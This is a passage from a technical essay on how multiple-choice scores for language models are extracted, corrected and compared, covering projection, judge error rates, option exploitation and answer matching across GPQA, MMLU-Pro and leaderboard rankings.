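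That assumption can fail badly when evaluators compare models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on two MMLU-Pro subjects, with Mistral Large as one of the judges. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points:

| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
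| Corrected with the same rates for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Corrected with separate rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, using the same rates for both models made the error much worse and put the wrong model ahead by 33 points. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones, with *s* − *g* at only 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. Separate rates removed most of the bias, but the 95% interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model did better.

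A projector probably separates correct from wrong traces much better than this judge did. But its false-credit rate may vary between models, for example if it is more likely to answer the question itself when a trace is muddled. An evaluator should therefore check the rates for each model before applying the same correction to all models.

PPI++, the method in the last row, starts from the hand-labelled accuracy and adjusts it:

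*a* = labelled accuracy + *λ*·(score on all traces − score on the labelled traces).

The weight *λ* is the value that makes the estimate as precise as possible. If the automatic scores contain little information, *λ* falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. The method is therefore more stable than dividing by a small *s* − *g*, although it overstated Gemma's lead in biology. It needs a random sample of the tested model's own traces, because a sample with a different share of correct answers would bias the result. The Rogan–Gladen formula can use such a sample as long as *s* and *g* stay the same.

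No formula can recover errors that do not show up in the score. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with automated transaction agents in which the model grader reported no cases. Without human labels, a reported rate of 0% does not limit how high the true rate could be. Similarly, an evaluator who finds no parsing failures knows that the procedure always returned a letter, but not how many of the letters were right.

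### What an evaluator should report

Verma recommends publishing the exact extraction rule, how it normalises answers, and what it does with missing, malformed or multiple answers. Fiedler adds the error rates and their uncertainty, and whether the evaluator estimated them separately for each model. For a multiple-choice score, a useful report would include:

- **The rule and its version.** This means the patterns in order, whether the first or last match counts, and which letters they accept. For a second model, it means the model's version, the full prompt, and whether it saw the question.
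- **Missing, multiple and tied answers.** The report should give the fallback rule, the treatment of outputs that name several options, and the way the procedure breaks ties.
- **Failures for each model.** An average can hide one model that fails far more often than the others. Outputs cut off at the token limit need their own count, along with the limit itself.
- **The hand check.** Readers need the number of correct and wrong traces in the sample and how many of each received credit. If the score is corrected, the uncorrected one should appear beside it.
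- **The score under at least two rules.** The evaluator can apply both to the same saved outputs at little cost.

The two rules should be ones that are likely to fail in different ways, such as a strict pattern that matches the answer line and a language model that reads the whole output. Two similar patterns may agree because they make the same mistake. If the two rules give scores that differ by more than the gap between the models being compared, the evaluator should read the outputs on which the rules disagree before ranking the models.

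## Do projected scores measure ability better than ordinary multiple-choice scores?

Yan and colleagues claim that ordinary multiple-choice tests exaggerate the differences between models, and that projected scores estimate more accurately how well each model solves problems. Their main evidence is that the gap between the best and worst of six models shrinks under projection. Parsing failures and false credit could account for much of that shrinkage, but other experiments support the idea that answer options help some models more than others.

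### How far the gap narrows

On GPQA Diamond, the scores in percent were:

| Model | Ordinary test | Projected by Phi-4 | Projected by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 20.7 | 32.8 | 35.3 |
| Gemma 2-9B | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 32.3 | 34.8 | 37.4 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 41.4 | 41.9 | 37.9 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 47.0 | 44.9 | 46.5 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 58.1 | 51.5 | 47.5 |
| **Gap between best and worst** | **37.4** | **19.7** | **12.1** |

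With Phi-4 as the projector, the lowest score rises by 11.1 points and the highest falls by 6.6, so the range narrows by 17.7 points. Only Llama and Gemma swap places in the ranking, and their scores differ by two questions. On ARC-Challenge, Phi-4 drops from first to third, but less than a point separates second place from fourth.

The gap also narrowed on the other two multiple-choice sets:

| Benchmark | Ordinary test | Each model projects its own traces | Phi-4 | GPT-4o |
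|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 13.2 | 10.7 | 5.2 | – |
| GPQA Main | 29.2 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 17.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 37.4 | 21.2 | 19.7 | 12.1 |

Yan and colleagues write that a more powerful projector gives a smaller gap. That holds on GPQA Diamond but not on GPQA Main, where the gap is wider with GPT-4o than with Phi-4.

An inaccurate scoring procedure can also produce a small gap between models. Assigning letters at random, for example, would produce almost no gap. The word-overlap rule described earlier, which often matched traces to the wrong options, gives gaps of 14.6 points on GPQA Diamond and 13.0 on GPQA Main, both smaller than the gaps with Phi-4 as the projector. Showing that projected scores are more accurate would require comparing them with an independent measure of which traces are right.

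### Do models reason better without the options?

Yan and colleagues also argue that hiding the options leads to better reasoning, especially from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. On the quantum question, one of their examples, Qwen 2.5-7B derived a valid formula when the options were hidden but altered it without justification when they were shown. Examples like this show that options can distract a model, but not how often they do.

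Another example comes from a version of the procedure for GSM8K, in which the tested model sees a problem with variables in place of names and numbers and writes a general formula. A second step then puts in the numbers. When asked how old Brett's sister is, Gemma wrote a correct formula that gives 38. On the ordinary test, it only restated the problem and offered further help. Gemma's score on 100 problems rose from 21% to 74% when Phi-4 put in the numbers.

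However, the ordinary GSM8K test ran in lm-evaluation-harness without the chat template these models are meant to use. The same omission made Phi-4 return almost nothing on GPQA. The two GSM8K tests therefore differ in template, prompt and problem wording, any of which could have improved Gemma's answers.

The GPQA comparison is fairer because the ordinary test used the right templates. When each model projected its own traces, Llama gained 11.1 points on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 on GPQA Main, while the other five models' scores changed by −7.6 to +1.0 points. If hiding the options generally improved small models' reasoning, Gemma and Qwen 2.5-7B should have gained more than they did. But the models had less information than in the ordinary test, so even an unchanged score could reflect better reasoning.

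Projection also uses two model calls instead of one, and the extra computation alone could raise scores. Yan and colleagues checked this with their self-reflection control, in which a model solves each problem twice. Llama lost 2.5 points on GPQA Diamond and 4.9 on GPQA Main, while Phi-4 gained 1.0 and 1.6. The gap between the two models therefore widened to about 41 points on GPQA Diamond and 36 on GPQA Main.

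This is good evidence that a second call alone doesn't narrow the gap. But the control required long reasoning and a tagged letter in the same reply, a combination Llama had trouble with. In projection, the second call only has to match a finished trace to an option. A better control would show the options from the start and use the second call only to extract the answer. If the gap narrowed as much under that control, hiding the options would not be the cause.

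### What else could narrow the gap?

Llama's parsing failures explain part of the narrowing, because they lowered its ordinary score and projected scoring had no such failures. As calculated earlier, counting the failures as random guesses reduces the ordinary gap on GPQA Diamond from 37.4 to 30.2 points, which accounts for about 7 of the 17.7 points of narrowing. The same adjustment on GPQA Main reduces the gap from 29.2 to 22.7 points, which accounts for almost half of the narrowing there.

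False credit could explain several more points, because projection shrinks gaps by the factor *s* − *g* (recovery rate minus false-credit rate) when models share the same rates. Gemma and Phi-4 make a useful test because few of their ordinary outputs failed to parse. Their gap is 27.8 points on the ordinary test and 19.7 when Phi-4 does the projecting. The corrected gap worked out earlier was 26.8 points with *g* at 0.25 and 22.3 with *g* at 0.10. False credit alone could therefore explain most of the difference between the two tests in the first case and about a third of it in the second. (Ordinary scores include lucky guesses too, so 27.8 points isn't the true difference in ability either.)

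Sampling error makes all these estimates rough. With 198 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The 17.7-point narrowing depends on four scores, and if their errors were independent, its standard error would be about 6.6 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain all of the narrowing but could easily explain several points of it.

| Explanation | Share of the 17.7 points |
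|---|---|
| Llama's parsing failures, counted as random guesses | about 7 |
| False credit, with *g* between 0 and 0.25 | 0 to 7 |
| Left for the effect of hiding the options, and anything else | 3 to 10 |

The 25-point narrowing with GPT-4o is harder to explain. Parsing failures would again account for about 7 points, and false credit at *g* = 0.25 for about 4. GPT-4o may also have answered some of the questions itself, which would pull every model's score towards its own (Vals AI lists two versions of GPT-4o at 50.3% and 53.8% on GPQA Diamond). That should have raised Qwen 2.5-14B's score, but it was 4 points lower than with Phi-4 as the projector. Since the gap on GPQA Main was wider with GPT-4o, the very small gap on GPQA Diamond may be partly due to chance.

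### What the options add

The points left over could reflect a real advantage that strong models get from seeing the options. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman and colleagues tested this idea with 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including ARC, MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. They varied what the model saw and when:

| Set-up | What the model sees while it reasons | What it sees afterwards |
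|---|---|---|
| Options first | question and options | – |
| No options | question | – |
| Options last | question | options |
| Options only | options | – |

Most models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with the options first than with no options. OpenAI's o3 gained less because it already scored 77.3% without options, which left it less room to improve.

Guessing would produce some of this difference. To remove it, Raman and colleagues define exploitation as

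*E* = (*A*_MC − 1/*k*) − *A*_FT · (*k* − 1)/*k*,

where *A*_MC is the accuracy with options first, *A*_FT is the accuracy with no options, and *k* is the number of options. Suppose that a model scores 90% with four options and 60% without them. Then

*E* = (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.20.

A model that solves 60% of the questions and guesses on the rest should score 60% plus a quarter of the other 40%, or 70%. This model scored 90%, so having the options raised its score by 20 points more than guessing would. In terms of the accounting identity, *E* is the ordinary score minus the score predicted with *s* = 1 and *g* = 1/*k*.

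Under the formula, a model with o3's free-text accuracy would be expected to score 83% on four-option questions, so o3's *E* can't exceed 17 points even if it answers all of them correctly. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that this makes o3 hard to assess.

*E* also counts some real knowledge as exploitation. A student who can't calculate an energy may still know enough about the subject to see that three of the four values are physically impossible. Options can also supply information missing from the question, such as the unit or the number of digits required. Grading errors can raise *E* too, because every correct free answer that the grader rejects lowers *A*_FT. The grader in this study was a program that compared numbers and formulas. As printed, the program rejects some correctly rounded numbers, so the values of *E* are probably somewhat too high.

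The options-only test gives more direct evidence, since a model that sees only the answer options can't be solving the question. Most models still scored above chance. The best, Qwen3-32B, scored 13 points above chance, and every reasoning model did better than every non-reasoning model. On three benchmarks, including ARC, every model scored significantly above chance.

Adding more wrong options helped only partly. After adjusting for the number of options, nearly all the non-reasoning models did worse on MMLU-Pro's options than on MMLU's, but still better than chance. The reasoning models did better on MMLU-Pro's options than the non-reasoning models did on MMLU's.

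Chandak and colleagues found larger effects by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the keyed answer from the options alone. On questions held out from training, it scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is about 10%. They give examples of clues it could have used. The keyed answer is the only option without a unit in one MMLU-Pro question, and is much longer than the rest in another. A model may not use such clues when it also sees the question, so these figures don't show how much the clues raise scores on the normal test.

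### "None of the above" and a second look at the options

Raman and colleagues then replaced one option in each question with "No other option is correct". On a four-option test, the new option replaced the keyed answer in a quarter of the questions and a wrong answer in the others. This makes elimination riskier because the right answer may be missing.

In the options-only test, the reasoning models' lead over the others fell from 12.6 to 5.3 points, partly because they picked the new option 55.8% of the time. The other models picked it 30.1% of the time, and it was correct 25% of the time. The reasoning models often treated the question as a trick in their reasoning, which suggests that their lead shrank partly because of a wrong assumption about the test's design.

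Reasoning models scored 2 to 15 points lower when they worked on the question alone and then saw options that included the new one than when they saw the normal options first. The drop was smaller for larger models. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model recognised 58% of the cases in which the keyed answer was missing. When it picked the new option, it was right 85% of the time, so it was not choosing that option simply because of its wording. In the researchers' table, QwQ-32B was right only 21% of the time when it picked this option, although they say that most reasoning models behaved similarly to the DeepSeek model.

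The options-last set-up was meant to separate reasoning from selection, but a reasoning model may solve the problem again once the options appear. It can check each option, work backwards or drop its earlier answer, so its final letter may depend little on the original trace.

To get around this, the researchers switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode for the second step. They also subtracted each model's options-only accuracy and counted a question as solved if either the free answer or the later letter was correct. Even with this generous count, all but one of the models they could test this way did better with the options first. The Qwen3 models benefited more than any non-reasoning model.

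Yan and colleagues' procedure gives better protection because the projector never receives the question, although a trace can still reveal it. All six models they tested are ordinary chat models, so their results don't show how much projection would change the scores of today's reasoning models.

These experiments support part of Yan and colleagues' claim. Large models gained more from the options than small ones, which widens the gap between strong and weak models on an ordinary test. Among reasoning models, however, the options can narrow the gap. Nearly all of these models scored above 90% when shown the options, and the three with the highest *E* had fewer than 14 billion parameters. An ordinary test would make these small models look closer to o3 than they are without options. Whether ordinary scores exaggerate or hide differences therefore depends on which models are compared.

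### Comparing the answer with a reference

In the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Raman and colleagues add that the wrong option a model picks often misrepresents its mistake.

An MMLU-Pro question printed by Chandak and colleagues asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen expands reversibly at constant temperature. The keyed answer is 0, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Gemma 3 27B calculated only the gas's gain, 2.88 J/K, and picked the closest option, 3.2 J/K. Someone who saw only the chosen letter would look for an error that leads to 3.2, which the model never calculated. If 3.2 had been the keyed answer, the same reasoning would have received full credit.

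Chandak and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out the options altogether. In what they call answer matching, the tested model receives only the question and writes a free answer. A second model then receives the question, that answer and the keyed answer as a reference, and decides whether the two match. Its instructions are:

- The answer must contain at least as much information as the reference. It can be more specific, so "Labrador" matches "dog".
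- Different wording is acceptable.
- A number must be within 1% of the reference.
- The matcher should only compare the two answers, without judging whether the response is correct.

Projection gives a wrong answer credit whenever the correct option is the closest one to it. Answer matching should give false credit much less often, because a wrong answer gets credit only if the matcher incorrectly marks it as equivalent to the reference answer.

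The researchers first tested the method on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition questions whose free answers a program can check. They graded one model, Qwen2.5-7B, in several ways and compared each set of grades with the program's, question by question. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which corrects for chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

| Grading method | Agreement (π) |
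|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without the reference | 0.72 |
| Tested model accepts or rejects each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

Accepting or rejecting each option separately gave the tested model a score of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But agreement between the two methods (π) was only 0.43, so they often disagreed about which questions the model had solved. In 85% of the scoring errors in ordinary multiple choice, the model got credit even though its free-text answer was wrong.

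MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond needed human graders. Two of the researchers each graded about 800 answers per benchmark from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. They kept only questions that both had approved for use without options, which were the 126 GPQA Diamond questions mentioned earlier and 493 from MMLU-Pro. On both sets, recent matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and even Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without the reference answer agreed with the humans less, and ordinary multiple-choice scoring agreed less still.

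The method also changed the rankings of 17 models. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up. R1 Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, and WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA Diamond. Scores on the 126 GPQA Diamond questions dropped by more than 20%, and the best model reached about 60%. Replacing the matcher with another model caused no statistically significant changes in rank.

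Free answers were shorter than multiple-choice ones, so the whole procedure cost about the same as an ordinary test or less.

### How far to trust answer matching

The human graders, like the matcher, compared each answer with the reference, so their agreement with the matcher shows that recent models can do this comparison well. It doesn't prove that free answers measure ability better than multiple choice, which depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Free answers are closer to ordinary use, in which people rarely give a chatbot four options, but a doctor choosing among a few known treatments faces something more like a multiple-choice question.

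The study also didn't include projection. Nobody has shown how often projected scores agree with human graders on the same traces, although that would be the most direct test of Yan and colleagues' claim.

Answer matching works only for some questions. An automatic filter cut MMLU-Pro from about 12,000 questions to 5,500, and human graders then rejected over a third of the questions they examined on each benchmark. The remaining questions leaned towards science and mathematics. Law, psychology and history lost the most questions, so a high score on the filtered set is weaker evidence of ability in those subjects. Questions with several correct answers need several reference answers, and tasks such as translation or proof writing need a different kind of grading.

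A model might also get undeserved credit from the matcher by giving vague answers or a list of possibilities. Chandak and colleagues suggest publishing multiple-choice scores alongside the matcher's scores, so that readers will be suspicious of a model that does well only with the matcher.

Some evaluators already use similar methods. Artificial Analysis includes HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 open-answer questions, in its current index and uses a language model to check whether each answer matches the reference. For MMMU Pro, a ten-option test with images, the company still extracts letters with regexes.

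### Small errors near the ceiling

The best models now miss so few GPQA Diamond questions that a handful of extraction errors could change their order. At the top of Vals AI's final ranking, dated September 1, 2026, were:

| Model | Score | Questions marked wrong, out of 198 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.45% | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.20% | 9.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 94.70% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.44% | 11 |
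| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93.94% | 12 |

The half questions suggest that each score is an average of two runs, probably one for each of the two prompts that Vals AI describes.

Suppose that a model answers 96% of the questions correctly, but the extraction rule misses correct answers on 2% of all questions. The score is then 94%, and a third of the apparent errors come from extraction. The same loss matters much less at lower scores:

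| Published score | Apparent errors | Share caused by a 2-point extraction loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 4% |
| 80% | 20% | 10% |
| 94% | 6% | 33% |

On GPQA Diamond, a 2-point loss is about four questions. That is the same as the gap between first place and Claude Opus 5, which is tied for seventh at 93.43%.

Vals AI's own rule could lose a few answers in this way. Vals AI prompts models to write "The correct answer is (insert answer here)", but the printed pattern requires a letter in parentheses. A model that writes "The correct answer is B" or gives the option's text would get no credit under that pattern. The ranking doesn't list parsing failures, so readers can't tell whether this happened. Some low scores look odd. Mistral Medium 3.5, for example, scored 34.85%, about half of Mistral Large 3's 68.43%, although it used over six times as many tokens per question. Missed answers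 could explain this, but so could cut-off outputs or a weaker model.

Comparing published scores is unlikely to reveal a loss as small as 2 points. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared its GPQA Diamond results with those that developers reported for eight models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. The two scores never differed by more than 2.8 points. This suggests the developers' procedures were not causing large errors, but the standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so the comparison could easily miss a 2-point loss. Applying two extraction rules to the same saved outputs would reveal such a loss without that noise.

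When accuracy is close to 100%, the recovery rate *s* affects a model's score much more than the false-credit rate *g*. If a model's free-response accuracy is 96%, raising *g* from 0 to 0.25 adds only 1 point to its score, while lowering *s* from 1 to 0.98 subtracts almost 2. This puts projection at a disadvantage, because even a model that solved every question could score no higher than *s*. On the expert explanations, Phi-4 as the projector recovered 98.5% of the keyed answers, but Llama 3.1-8B recovered only 92.9%, so a perfect model projected by Llama would be expected to score below the top ten on Vals AI's list.
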